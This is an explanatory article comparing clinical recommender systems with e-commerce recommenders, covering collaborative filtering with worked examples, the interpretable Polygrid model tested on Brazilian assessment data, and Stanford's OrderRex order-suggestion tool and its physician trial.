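# Why healthcare recommender systems face harder requirements than e-commerce recommenders

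## How e-commerce and clinical recommenders work

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person from a larger set. An e-commerce recommender suggests goods for sale and learns mainly from clicks, purchases and ratings. A clinical recommender suggests tests, drugs, referrals or other care for a particular patient. The two share much of their mathematics, and engineers have often started from e-commerce methods when building clinical recommenders. Researchers disagree about how much clinical recommenders can borrow from e-commerce, because bad advice about a drug can do far more harm than a bad product recommendation.

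Both kinds of recommender pick a few items from a long list to suit one person. An online shop may have millions of products and room for only ten on the page. *Information Discovery in E-commerce* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that large shops usually choose them in two stages. A retrieval step searches the whole catalogue and keeps a small set of candidates. A ranking step then orders the candidates, typically to raise the share of products that people click on or buy. If the ten products are poor, the customer scrolls past them.

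Suppose a nurse in south-west France has just assessed an 80-year-old woman who lives alone, and must decide which referrals and advice to put in the woman's care plan. *Implementation of the WHO integrated care for older people (ICOPE) programme* (Tavassoli, de Souto Barreto et al., 2022) describes a public health programme in which professionals, many of them nurses, make this kind of decision. They assessed 958 people in depth and drew on 22 kinds of referral and advice. They referred 430 people to a physiotherapist, 285 to an eye specialist and 165 to a memory clinic. The staff chose without a recommender. A clinical recommender could learn from records like theirs, but missing a memory clinic referral would be a different sort of mistake from showing a shopper dull products.

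### The shop's table

Many e-commerce recommenders start from a user-item matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. A filled cell records what the shop knows about that pair. Some of this is explicit feedback, such as ratings and reviews, which customers give on purpose. The rest is implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and items left in a cart. Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to interpret, since people buy gifts and click on things they don't like. An empty cell is also ambiguous, because the customer may dislike the product or may never have seen it.

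Density is the share of cells that hold a value:

density = filled cells ÷ (number of rows × number of columns)

Suppose a shop has a million customers and 100,000 products, and the average customer has bought or rated 50 products. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each product has 100 billion cells, of which 50 million hold a value. Its density, the share of cells that hold a value, is 0.05%. A table with so few filled cells is called sparse.

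Collaborative filtering predicts what suits a person from the records of similar people or similar items. In the invented table below, three customers have rated some of four products from 1 to 5.

| | Kettle | Tent | Teapot | Camping lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Nine of the twelve cells hold a rating, so the density is 0.75, far higher than in any real shop. *Recommender Systems for Health Informatics* (Calero Valdez, Ziefle and colleagues, 2016) lists several ways to fill a missing cell, such as Ana's rating for the teapot. Ana's own average of 3 carries no information about teapots, and the teapot's average of 3.5 doesn't reflect her taste. A better method gives more weight to ratings from customers who resemble Ana.

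A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. It treats each customer's ratings as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows: 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. On the kettle and the tent, which all three customers have rated, the sums are:

- Ana and Ben: (5×4 + 1×2) ÷ (√26 × √20) = 22 ÷ 22.8 ≈ 0.96
- Ana and Carla: (5×1 + 1×5) ÷ (√26 × √26) = 10 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.38

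The prediction is an average of Ben's and Carla's teapot ratings, weighted by these similarities: (0.96×5 + 0.38×2) ÷ (0.96 + 0.38) ≈ 4.1. Ana probably likes teapots, so the shop shows her one.

The prediction for the lantern is less reliable because only Carla has rated it. The weighted average is (0.38×4) ÷ 0.38, which is just Carla's 4. Ana gave the tent the lowest rating, yet the method predicts that she will like a camping lantern almost as much as a teapot, because the only evidence comes from the customer least like her. In a shop, a poor prediction like this wastes a slot on the page. Schäfer, Hors-Fraile and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Health (Aware) Recommender Systems*, give very sparse data as the most important reason people may not trust collaborative filtering in high-risk fields.

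Working systems use more refined versions of this idea, such as matrix factorisation, which gives each customer and each product a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the customer's list by the product's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It adjusts the numbers until these predictions are close to the known ratings, then uses the same calculation to fill in the empty cells. Calero Valdez and colleagues report that this method outperforms the neighbour-based method above and partly overcomes sparsity. Predicting ratings for a new customer, whose row is empty, is still difficult, and engineers call this problem cold start.

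### What goes into a clinical recommender, and what comes out

Some early writers on health recommenders envisioned systems that recommend information, a much milder task than choosing treatments. Wiesner and Pfeifer (2014), in *Health Recommender Systems*, defined the recommended item as a piece of scientifically proven or generally accepted medical information, which the software matched to an individual's health record. A physician might receive a guideline or research article about the case, while a patient might receive a plain-language page about a disease in the record. Under this definition, the most likely failure is an irrelevant or confusing document.

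Two years later, Calero Valdez and colleagues used a longer list of items that included diagnoses, therapies and medication alongside food and exercise. They noted that a bad therapy could reduce someone's quality of life for years, whereas a bad film may waste 90 minutes. Schäfer and colleagues pointed out that shops want to find what people like, and past choices are good evidence of that. But a person with diabetes may like ice cream, and a recommender that learns only from past choices will keep suggesting it. They concluded that a health recommender needs information about diseases, needs and circumstances as well as preferences.

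"Health recommender" now covers this whole range, from walking routes to prescriptions. A clinical recommender is a narrower kind that proposes care for a particular patient. Its information about the patient comes largely from the medical record, such as diagnoses, current drugs and test results. It may also use scores from standardised assessments, validated questionnaires or examinations that score every patient on the same health dimensions. The French programme used several, including a mobility test scored from 0 to 12, a cognitive test scored from 0 to 30 and a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which higher scores indicate worse depression.

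The outputs vary as much. A review of the field, *Do recommender systems function in the health domain* (2020), lists a system that proposes nursing care plans from hospital data, one that suggests therapies for patients with skin disease and one that recommends diabetes drugs to doctors. The first two use collaborative filtering, the method in the teapot example, so it has already reached patient care, at least in research. More recent designs put several proposals into one package. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, gives an example that combines draft orders for an urgent case-management consultation and for physiotherapy and occupational therapy evaluations with a nursing task. A human must sign off the higher-risk actions.

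Hospitals had software that advised clinicians long before anyone called it a recommender. The older name, clinical decision support, covers any program that advises a clinician about a specific patient at the time of a decision. Its classic form applies rules written by experts, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders drug B for a patient who takes drug A. A recommender more often ranks a set of options, and it may learn the ranking from past records. The boundary between the two is loose. The diabetes system in the 2020 review is knowledge-based, meaning that it uses encoded medical knowledge, and Calero Valdez and colleagues remark that a health recommender can easily turn into a decision support system, depending on the options it can recommend.

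### One care plan as a prediction task

The nurse's decision can be treated as multilabel classification, a standard machine learning task in which software predicts which of several labels apply to a case. Any number of labels may apply at once. *An Interpretable Recommendation Model for Psychometric Data* (de Lima, Castro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to describe a care plan this way, using the French programme as its example.

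In an invented example, the 80-year-old woman scores 5 out of 12 for mobility, 28 out of 30 for cognition and 20 out of 30 for nutrition, and she has trouble with the near-vision chart. The nurse refers her to a physiotherapist and an eye specialist and gives her nutritional advice. The training data has two tables, with one row for her in each. Her row in the first table holds her scores. Her row in the second has 22 cells, one for each possible referral or piece of advice, with ones in the three cells that match the nurse's decisions and zeros in the other 19. The software uses many such pairs of rows to learn a function that turns the scores into the ones and zeros.

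With 22 labels there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible plans. Binary relevance, one of the simplest methods, avoids searching through them by training a separate yes-or-no predictor for each label and combining the outputs. Because each predictor works alone, the method cannot learn that one referral sometimes makes another unnecessary. When the order of the items matters, the task becomes label ranking. De Lima and colleagues mention a Brazilian assessment form on which professionals sort the plan by priority, with the interventions that can reduce functional decline at the top.

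Suppose the software proposes the physiotherapist and the nutritional advice but leaves out the eye specialist. It has 21 of 22 cells right. Hamming loss, the share of wrong cells, is 1/22, or about 0.045. Subset accuracy accepts only a perfect match, so the whole plan counts as a failure. Both metrics measure agreement with the nurse, so if she overlooked something, the software is scored as correct for overlooking it too.

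Clinical recommenders can work much like e-commerce ones. The model that de Lima and colleagues built places patients and interventions in the same abstract space and multiplies their representations to get a score, as matrix factorisation does with customers and products. The patient's representation comes from a formal assessment, whereas a shop would use a customer's past purchases.

### Explanations and the person who checks them

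Much of the argument about clinical recommenders depends on whether a professional can tell good advice from bad, and a few terms come up repeatedly.

A model is interpretable if a trained user can follow how it computes its output. For example, a model might give one point for a slow walking test and one for a recent fall, and recommend a physiotherapist at two points. De Lima and colleagues adopt a test in which people see the input and the explanation and try to work out the model's output. The more often they succeed, the more interpretable the model is. The result also depends on the reader, since a gerontologist knows what a mobility score means, unlike a passer-by.

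A faithful explanation shows what the model actually computed. For the points score, it could be a screen showing the patient's two points and the threshold of two. A post hoc explanation comes from a second method, applied after an opaque model has given its answer. For example, after a neural network recommends the physiotherapist, another program alters the inputs one at a time, records how the output changes and reports that the walking test mattered most. That report may well be right, but it is an estimate of the network's behaviour based only on its inputs and outputs.

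With an expert in the loop, a professional judges each recommendation before it reaches the patient. De Lima and colleagues cite a nursing home system that uses a questionnaire on 72 aspects of residents' care. Because the full questionnaire is so long, each resident answers only 16 questions. The software combines these answers with hundreds of complete questionnaires from other people and suggests further preferences to the manager, who can accept or ignore them. The system has a human reviewer but offers no explanations, so a designer can adopt one safeguard without the other.

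### Three claimed differences and four views

de Lima and colleagues set out three contrasts between the shop and the clinic. One is the stakes: irrelevant suggestions in a shop mainly cost the system its users' trust, while a clinical recommendation can do harm. Another is the data. Shops have sparse records of thousands of items, whereas in some areas of healthcare every patient has a score on every dimension of the assessment, as if every film-goer had rated the same set of films. The claim concerns the table of scores, and its authors make it for particular niches such as primary care for older people; measured densities differ a good deal from one clinical dataset to another. The remaining contrast is explanation. A shop can probably do without it, but a professional who has to judge a recommendation would probably benefit from an explanation, preferably one that is faithful and easy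 to interpret.

People who agree that the stakes differ still disagree about how to design clinical recommenders. Some want separate models for clinical use, built around the data that each profession collects and open to inspection by its members. Others would keep the e-commerce methods and add safety limits, such as a filter that removes any drug likely to interact dangerously with those the patient already takes. A third group cares less about how a model reaches its answer than about proof that patients do better when clinicians use it. A fourth group would base the requirements on the harm that a particular piece of advice could do, rather than on whether it comes from a shop or a clinic, so an online shop selling medicines might face stricter demands than a hospital app suggesting recipes.

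## The view that clinical recommendation needs its own models

Primary care for older people is the clearest case for giving clinical recommenders their own models. De Lima and colleagues argue that a recommender there would probably benefit from using the standardised assessments that professionals already rely on, and from giving faithful explanations. Professionals in this field score every patient on the same dimensions, choose from a short list of referrals and can judge a recommendation before it reaches the patient. The team designed its model, Polygrid, for these conditions.

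After an assessment, a nurse has a complete row of scores for a new patient, so a model can make a prediction at the first visit without the cold start problem that shops face. ICOPE, the World Health Organization's programme for older people and the basis of the French programme, uses such rows. *Identification of pre-frail/frail older adults using the Integrated Care for Older People* (2025) describes ICOPE's aim as reaching as many people aged 60 and over as possible, robust or frail. Staff then match the care to whichever capacity has declined, whether nutrition, the senses, mood, cognition or mobility. *Implementation and validation of the WHO ICOPE framework in andorra* (2025) reports that every participant in a pilot in Andorra completed the full assessment, even if the short screening test had found nothing wrong. The French programme reached more than 10,000 people but assessed only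 958 in depth, so whether the table of scores is complete depends partly on whom the staff decide to assess.

The list of options is also short. The French programme has 22 kinds of referral and advice, few enough that a model can have a separate set of weights for each one and a professional can look through them all.

The nurse also has to judge each suggestion on the patient's behalf, which is easier if the nurse can see why the software made it. Of the 40 recommenders for older people that de Lima and colleagues reviewed, only two gave faithful explanations and also used standardised assessments.

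Standard classifiers such as decision trees, several of which the team compared with Polygrid, can produce complete scores and a short list well, so those two requirements don't by themselves justify a new kind of model. The case for a purpose-built model therefore depends mainly on the explanation, and on how much accuracy a clinic would give up to get it.

### Scores with a common cause

Polygrid takes psychometric data, which are scores from instruments that measure things nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life. One is WHOQOL-BREF, a World Health Organization questionnaire with 26 questions. Of these, 24 cover four domains: physical health (seven questions), psychological well-being (six), social relationships (three) and the person's environment (eight). The other two cover health and quality of life in general. People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The scorer reverses the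 answers to negatively worded questions, averages the answers in each domain and multiplies by four, which gives four scores between 4 and 20.

The theory behind such instruments treats the scores as effects of a common cause:

score in domain k = λₖ × η + error

Here η (eta) is the person's true level of the hidden trait, and λₖ (lambda) is the strength of its effect on domain k. If every λ is positive, people with a better quality of life should tend to score higher in all four domains, so the domain scores should be positively correlated. In the WHOQOL-BREF data that de Lima and colleagues used, the correlations between domains ranged from 0.33 to 0.59. Purchases have no comparable theory behind them, and someone who buys one kind of product may or may not want another.

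Because the scores tend to move together, a radar chart can summarise them. It gives each domain its own spoke and joins the scores into a polygon. A person who is doing well has a large polygon, and a single weak domain shows up as a dent. Five research groups had separately proposed such charts for displaying the assessments of older people. Polygrid uses the chart for both display and calculation.

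### From a polygon to a recommendation

To train the model, the software goes through these steps:

1. It divides each score by the highest score that anyone in the data got in that domain, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1.
2. It marks each scaled score on its own spoke of a disc with a radius of 1 and joins the marks into a polygon. Four domains put the spokes 90 degrees apart, and five put them 72 degrees apart.
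3. It cuts the disc into cells with rings and sectors, like a dartboard. The designer chooses how many there are and where they go.
4. It measures how much of the polygon's area falls in each cell. These areas are the features, the numbers from which the model predicts.
5. For each label, such as a referral to a physiotherapist, it finds one weight per cell. The weighted areas should add up to nearly 1 for people who got the referral and nearly 0 for people who didn't. The default method is least squares, which picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
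6. It tries a range of thresholds on the training data and keeps those that best reproduce the known labels.

For a new patient, the software draws the polygon, measures the area in each cell and computes a score for every label:

label score = w₁ × (area in cell 1) + w₂ × (area in cell 2) + …

It recommends each label whose score reaches the threshold. If a person can have only one label, it picks the label with the highest score.

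Matrix factorisation also multiplies two lists of numbers, but training adjusts both lists until the predictions fit, and their entries have no names. In Polygrid, the patient's list comes directly from the drawing, and training sets only the weights for each label.

Some professionals sort a care plan by priority. For these plans, the team changed step 5 so that the software fits the weights to shares that reflect the order, instead of to ones and zeros. In a plan with two referrals, for example, the more urgent one counts as 2/3 and the other as 1/3.

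### Working through participant 89

Participant 89 in the WHOQOL-BREF data scored 13.1 for physical health, 11.3 for psychological well-being, 12.0 for social relationships and 10.5 for environment. The task is to label the person's quality of life good or poor, which is simpler than producing a care plan. De Lima and colleagues took the correct labels from a published rule that counts quality of life as good if the four scores add up to at least 60. Participant 89's scores total 46.9, so the correct label is poor. Participant 30 scored 14.9, 15.3, 17.3 and 16.0, for a total of 63.5, so the correct label is good.

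After scaling, participant 89 scores 0.767 for physical health, 0.630 for psychological well-being, 0.600 for social relationships and 0.525 for environment. In the simplest layout, the disc has one ring and four sectors, and each sector lies between two neighbouring spokes. The part of the polygon inside a sector is a right-angled triangle, and its area is half the product of the scores on those two spokes.

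| Cell between these spokes | Participant 89 | Participant 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological and environment | ½ × 0.630 × 0.525 = 0.165 | 0.341 |
| Environment and physical | ½ × 0.525 × 0.767 = 0.201 | 0.347 |
| Physical and social | ½ × 0.767 × 0.600 = 0.230 | 0.376 |
| Social and psychological | ½ × 0.600 × 0.630 = 0.189 | 0.369 |
| Whole polygon | about 0.79 | about 1.43 |

The team fitted this version with ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages very large weights, and let the software add a constant to each label's score. The whole model has ten numbers: four weights and a constant for each of the two labels. For participant 89 the sums are:

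- good: 1.097 − 1.303 = −0.206
- poor: −1.097 + 2.303 = 1.206

The software picks poor. For participant 30, the scores are 2.033 − 1.303 = 0.730 for good and −2.033 + 2.303 = 0.270 for poor, so it picks good. In both cases, the weighted area for the good label is about 1.4 times the plain area. In effect, the model labels polygons good if their area is above about 1.3 and poor if it is below.

With the constants, this layout labelled 97.8% of test cases correctly. With plain least squares and no constants, it labelled 59.2% correctly, barely better than labelling everyone poor, since 59 of the 100 people belong in that group. Without constants, if a polygon's area doubles in every cell, both label scores double too, so the higher one stays higher. A one-ring model without constants therefore responds to the polygon's shape but not its size, while the correct label depends on a total that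 closely follows size. A second ring can also solve the problem, because a growing polygon spills into the outer cells. Two rings of equal width reached 98.3% accuracy without constants.

A nurse could get the same label by adding four numbers, so this example shows little more than the arithmetic. Choosing among 22 referrals is harder because each may depend on a different combination of scores.

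### Why the diagram is a faithful explanation

Polygrid's explanation is a grid of radar charts. The patient's polygon is at the left of a row. The top of the grid has one disc for each label, with its cells coloured by weight, and a bar at the side shows the number each colour represents. The patient's polygon appears again where the row meets each label's column, and this copy is filled with that label's colours. A tag beside it gives the label's score and is green if the software recommends the label.

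De Lima and colleagues define an explanation's faithfulness as the degree to which someone can extract from it the calculations behind the prediction. Polygrid does well by this definition because a reader with some patience could take the diagram for participant 89, measure the area in each cell, multiply by the weights, add the constant and arrive at −0.206 and 1.206. The software draws the charts from the same numbers it used for the prediction. Unlike post hoc explanations, the charts don't rely on a second model that might misrepresent the original.

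The team argues that professionals can make sense of the diagram because each part of it keeps a meaning they already know. The corners of the polygon are scores from an instrument they have trained to use. The area stands for the overall trait, such as quality of life, and the coloured pieces are parts of the same polygon. A neural network may have fewer weights than a Polygrid model and still be harder to read, because its intermediate values don't correspond to anything in the clinic.

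The claim about area can be proved under some assumptions. Suppose measurement error is negligible, all the domains have the same range, and person A has more of the hidden trait than person B. Then A scores higher than B on every spoke. Each triangle in A's polygon has longer sides along the spokes than the matching triangle in B's, so A's polygon has a larger area.

Real people are often better in one domain and worse in another, so the order of the spokes affects the polygon's area. For example, two people with scaled scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 both have a total of 2, but the area is 0.5 if the high scores are on neighbouring spokes and 0.18 if they are on opposite spokes. The team compared pairs of people with different totals to see how often the person with the higher total had the smaller polygon. This never happened in the WHOQOL-BREF data. It happened in about 0.8% of pairs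 in a Brazilian national survey and 6.6% of pairs among people receiving home care in São Paulo. The instrument used in São Paulo fits the theory of a single common cause less well, which may explain the difference.

A faithful explanation also depends on which model it describes. For the good-or-poor task, the team found three layouts with accuracies between 97.8% and 98.3%, and they note that different layouts give quite different explanations for the same label. Each diagram correctly shows its own model's calculation, but a nurse who wants to know why a patient needs a physiotherapist could still get a different explanation depending on where the designer put the rings.

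### Testing Polygrid on stored records

De Lima and colleagues wanted data from ICOPE programmes but couldn't get them, because of data protection rules or because the studies were still running, so they used three Brazilian collections of assessments instead. The first, which is the WHOQOL-BREF data from the worked example, covers 100 people who took part in university activities for older adults in São Carlos. The second covers 510 people receiving home care in São Paulo. The third is a sample of 718 people from a national survey of ageing. Only the São Paulo collection has referrals, and only for 128 people.

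The team made five datasets from each collection, 15 in all. In each group of five, one dataset has a single category per person, such as healthy, pre-frail or frail. Two allow several labels per person, chosen from 11 or 22. The other two are similar but also rank the labels by priority. The 128 people with real referrals make up one of the 15 datasets.

For the other datasets with several labels or rankings, the team generated synthetic referrals on the principle that people with similar needs should get similar care. They used a clustering program to put people with similar scores into groups, which could overlap, and treated membership of a group as a referral. They adjusted the process to give realistic numbers of referrals per person, about 1.1 as in the São Paulo records or about 4.5 as in the French programme.

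Using synthetic referrals was a reasonable way around a shortage of data, but it makes the test easier because the referrals depend only on the scores that the models receive as input. A real nurse may also consider the patient's family, wishes and medical history. A model that recovers the clusters has learned a pattern in the scores, which is weak evidence that it could reproduce a nurse's decisions.

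Polygrid had eight rivals:

- linear regression and ridge regression
- a small neural network with one hidden layer
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores
- a random forest, which combines many decision trees
- a separate decision tree for each label, and a separate random forest for each label
- random guessing

The team tried 3,456 settings for Polygrid on each dataset and kept the best one for each metric. They then matched the rivals' size to Polygrid's, measured by how many numbers each model stores, because they consider larger models harder to interpret. They couldn't adjust the two regressions, which have a fixed size. Searching only Polygrid's settings probably gave it an advantage. The size limit also puts random forests at a disadvantage, since they get much of their strength from having many trees.

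The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best, for getting a person's labels or ranking exactly right.

| Model | Nine datasets with categories or labels | Six datasets with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Polygrid | 2.33 | 3.50 |
| Small neural network | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Decision tree | 3.56 | 1.17 |
| Random forest | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Separate tree for each label | 4.44 | 2.83 |
| Ridge regression | 4.89 | 7.33 |
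| Separate forest for each label | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Linear regression | 7.22 | 7.67 |
| Random guessing | 9.00 | 9.00 |

Polygrid has the best average in the first column, but its lead is uneven across datasets. It led on the three datasets with single categories, apart from some ties. The team attributes this to the categories coming largely from cut-offs on total scores, which the polygon's area follows. This is useful because professionals often sort patients by risk this way, though a nurse can add up a total without software.

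Polygrid led on three of the six datasets with several labels, the two from São Carlos and the one with real referrals. The real referrals are a weak basis for comparison, however, because 86 of the 128 people had the same one. On that dataset, random guessing beat all of Polygrid's rivals on a metric that weights rare and common labels equally. On the other three datasets, which have more people and synthetic referrals, the neural network, the decision tree and the separate trees all beat Polygrid.

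Polygrid did worse at ranking labels than at choosing them. The decision tree produced more exactly correct rankings than Polygrid on five of the six datasets, and Polygrid never clearly beat it. On a metric that gives credit for a partly correct order, Polygrid came close to the tree and the neural network. To find the cause, the team compared two versions of the São Carlos data. When the task changed from choosing labels to ranking them, the number of labels that Polygrid missed rose from 7 to 22, while its false alarms fell from 28 to 20. The team suspects that the cause is the step that turns the order into shares. They advise anyone considering field use to start with choosing labels and leave ranking for later.

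### What a readable model gives up

De Lima and colleagues also asked why the neural network and the decision tree won where they did. The network's advantage more likely comes from learning which combinations of scores to use as features than from having more features. Polygrid's cells stay where the designer put them, and when the researchers ran it with roughly as many cells as the network had hidden units, it was still much less accurate.

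A decision tree also adapts to the data by setting its own cut-off points for each score. The team tried to use these cut-offs for Polygrid's rings. On one dataset the tree had learned 43 cut-offs, on average about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that average spacing would need 50 rings, and matching the smallest gap would make the diagram impossible to inspect. The team settled on about 24 rings, which improved accuracy modestly, but the tree was still more accurate.

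So there is a real conflict between accuracy and a readable picture, and the size limit doesn't remove it. The most accurate Polygrid settings were often large. On the São Paulo data with 22 synthetic referrals, the best version had seven rings and 15 sectors, or 105 cells. With a weight for each cell and each referral, that makes 2,310 weights. The team themselves describe a neural network with about 2,000 weights as too big to interpret well. Even on the dataset with 128 real referral records, the version with the most exact matches had 60 cells and, with its constants, 671 numbers. (A version with 121 numbers did best on Hamming loss, the share of wrong cells.)

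Small models can sometimes be nearly as accurate as larger ones. On the national survey data with six categories, a model with 450 weights was right 79.8% of the time and one with 36 weights was right 79.4%. But nobody has yet shown that a model small enough to read is accurate enough to use for a care plan with 22 possible referrals.

### Can people read the diagram?

De Lima and colleagues ran an online study in 2024 to find out whether people can follow the diagrams. The 56 participants, mostly students, came from three Brazilian universities and had an average age of 24. They saw four measurements of an iris flower and had to decide which of three species it belonged to, using Polygrid's diagram with the answers removed.

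Each participant used two kinds of diagram, Polygrid's own with radar charts and one that showed the same information in bar charts, which earlier research had found effective for similar tasks. About half of the participants started with each kind. For each diagram, they watched a video, did three easy warm-up tasks and then classified eight flowers. The team discarded the results of ten people who failed a warm-up task, which left 46. Six of those ten had used a phone, against the advice in the invitation.

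| | Polygrid diagram | Bar chart diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Average time per task | 11.5 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Agreement between participants (1 = complete) | 0.906 | 0.878 |

The difference in correct answers is too small to favour either diagram. Participants were clearly faster with the polygons, though, and agreed with one another slightly more often. Nine of the 15 people who left comments said they preferred Polygrid's diagram.

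People also made different mistakes with the two diagrams. All eight people who saw one flower as bars classified it correctly, but only four of them did so with polygons. For another flower, all nine were right with polygons and only five with bars. The average accuracy, about 91% for both diagrams, doesn't show these differences, but in a clinic it would matter which patients a diagram makes hard to judge.

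The participants matched Polygrid's output 92.7% of the time, so the diagram is easy to interpret by the team's test. But they may not have followed the model's calculation. Each label's disc also carries an outline, which shows the average scores of everyone with that label. Participants were told in the videos to compare the flower's polygon with these outlines and to use the coloured weights only to break ties. The model calculates its prediction from the weighted areas and doesn't use the outlines. Comparing outlines works well for irises, but it would give the wrong idea of what the model did for a patient whose polygon resembles one outline while the weights favour another label.

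The team considered using the real referrals from São Paulo but chose flowers instead, partly because the referral records were too vague. The most common entry was a referral to specialised care, with no mention of whether that meant physiotherapy, neurology or cardiology. The decisions also looked inconsistent. Some people with serious mouth and teeth problems had no referral to the oral health team, while others with few such problems did. A flower has a definite species, which makes for a cleaner test, but a test on flowers leaves out much of what makes a care plan difficult.

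The diagrams in the study were very simple, with one ring, four sectors and three labels, which makes 12 weights, compared with 2,310 in the largest version above. De Lima and colleagues say they can't tell whether the benefits would hold with more rings, sectors or labels, and they propose a study with care professionals and real referrals. Until someone runs that study, the evidence on accuracy and on readability comes from models of very different sizes.

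### When the assessment is too long

The argument for purpose-built models assumes that professionals will fill in the whole assessment, but in United States nursing homes they often don't. Gannod, Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *A machine learning recommender system to tailor preference assessments*, report that homes find the length of the full questionnaire, the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory, a barrier to using it. The nursing home system mentioned earlier was a response to this problem. It asks residents 16 of the 72 questions and suggests further preferences to the manager.

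They took the 16 questions from another standard assessment and developed the software using answers from 255 residents. Tennessee Tech, Gannod's university, compares the software to the recommendations on Amazon and Netflix, and gives its recall as 80.2%. Recall is the share of a resident's important preferences that the software finds. If 30 of the unasked questions mattered to a resident, it would typically find about 24 and miss six. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a manager can't tell from this figure alone how many of the suggestions are worth following up.

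A follow-up paper, *A comparison of three recommender strategies for facilitating person-centered care*, compared rules with collaborative filtering based on similar people or items, the family of methods from the teapot example. The nursing home had one standard questionnaire for everyone, much like the clinics that de Lima and colleagues describe. But it took staff and residents too long to complete, and when they skipped questions, the table had gaps again. E-commerce methods were a natural way to fill the gaps, and a wrong guess here would rarely injure anyone.

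## The view that e-commerce methods carry over once safety limits are added

A hospital record resembles a customer's purchase history. It holds a dated list of the tests, drugs and scans that doctors ordered for each patient, and most patients have had only a small share of what the hospital offers. Engineers who take this view train e-commerce algorithms on such records, but they apply the safety limit at different points. Some leave it to the doctor who places the order, some filter the finished list of recommendations, and others build it into the model's training.

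### Counting what doctors order together

OrderRex, which Jonathan Chen and colleagues developed at Stanford University, copies Amazon's "customers who bought A also bought B" almost directly. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016) describe the method in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*. They started with the records of more than 74,000 Stanford inpatients, which contain over 27,000 kinds of item, including drugs, tests, results and diagnoses. They dropped the rare kinds, leaving about 3,000 that still covered 95% of the entries. For every pair of items, the software counts the patients who had both within 24 hours.

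These counts give a score for each possible suggestion:

score of order B, given item A = patients with A followed by B ÷ patients with A

For example, if 200 past patients arrived short of breath and doctors ordered a chest X-ray for 90 of them within a day, the X-ray scores 45%. When the next such patient arrives, the software sorts the candidate orders by score and shows the top ones.

This ranking favours orders that nearly everyone gets, so OrderRex also makes a second list of orders that are unusually common among patients with item A. Ip (2022), in *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral*, used the same approach for children referred to hormone specialists. Among children with a low level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, 57.7% had a free thyroxine test and 42.3% had a total tri-iodothyronine test. The thyroxine test was just as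 common in referred children without the low result, but the tri-iodothyronine test was 16 times as common in children with the low result as in those without it. The tri-iodothyronine test is therefore a more specific suggestion, even though it ranks lower by frequency.

On 582 later referrals, 48% of the software's top four suggestions matched what the specialists ordered, compared with 37% for a fixed list of the most common orders. Twelve specialists also judged the suggestions for several typical referrals. For high thyroid-stimulating hormone, at least 11 of the 12 approved each of the top four suggestions. None approved the fifth or sixth, a vitamin D test and a cortisol test, which both scored below 10%. Ip concluded that the algorithm wasn't accurate enough to run without a person but could help a referring doctor.

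The counts go out of date as medical habits change. Chen and colleagues used the first four hours of each patient's hospital stay to predict the orders for the next 24 hours, testing on patients admitted in 2013. With counts from 2009, 30% of the top ten suggestions matched real orders, compared with 37% with counts from 2012. Adding the older years to the 2012 data didn't help. For pneumonia, for example, the top suggestions in 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, included respiratory isolation and the flu drug oseltamivir. By 2012 antibiotics had replaced them.

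### Testing OrderRex with physicians

*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 43 physicians. Each worked through five simulated cases, such as bacterial meningitis and a blood clot in the lungs, on a screen that imitated the hospital's software. Three cases, chosen at random, came with OrderRex suggestions. In all five, the physicians could search for orders by hand or use the hospital's standard order lists.

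The simulated patients' conditions changed with their treatment. For example, the meningitis patient improved after a prompt lumbar puncture and antibiotics but got worse if the physician waited for a head scan first. Four physicians who had designed the cases scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). Their independent scores agreed only moderately, so they met to agree on shared scores.

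The average score per order was 0.11 points lower with suggestions (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.20), so the trial found no clear difference in quality. Physicians placed about 9% more orders when they had suggestions (a median of 16 per case, compared with 15 without) and took about as long. They used the suggestions in 98% of the cases where they were available, and about 95% of participants agreed the system would be useful in their work.

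The trial is good evidence that physicians will use a shop-style recommender, and it suggests that a large drop in the average quality of orders is unlikely. But the main outcome covers only the orders physicians placed, so forgetting an antibiotic doesn't lower it. The extra orders may also have been a drawback, since their average quality was no better.

OrderRex recommends orders that are common in past practice and has no built-in measure of whether they are good. In a plain-language summary of the project, Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, its developers ask whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". They argue that the realistic alternative is a doctor relying on individual experience, and that compliance with evidence-based guidelines ranges from 20% to 80%. A neural network from the same group, *ClinicNet* (2020), predicts orders more accurately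 than the older algorithms and checklists written by hospital committees, but it also learns from past practice.

### Ranking psoriasis drugs by how similar patients responded

A recommender can avoid copying habits by recording how patients did on each treatment. In *A pharmaceutical therapy recommender system enabling shared decision-making*, Gräßer, Tesch and colleagues (2021) kept the collaborative filtering used by online shops but replaced ratings with treatment results. Their data came from a German university clinic for psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, and covered 22 treatments and 852 consultations with a known treatment and result.

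The team scored each result from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) by averaging the physician's verdict with the change in a standard measure of the skin's condition, and subtracting points if the patient had side effects. To predict how a new patient would do on a drug, the software finds the most similar past consultations and averages the results of the patients who had taken that drug, weighted by similarity as in the teapot example.

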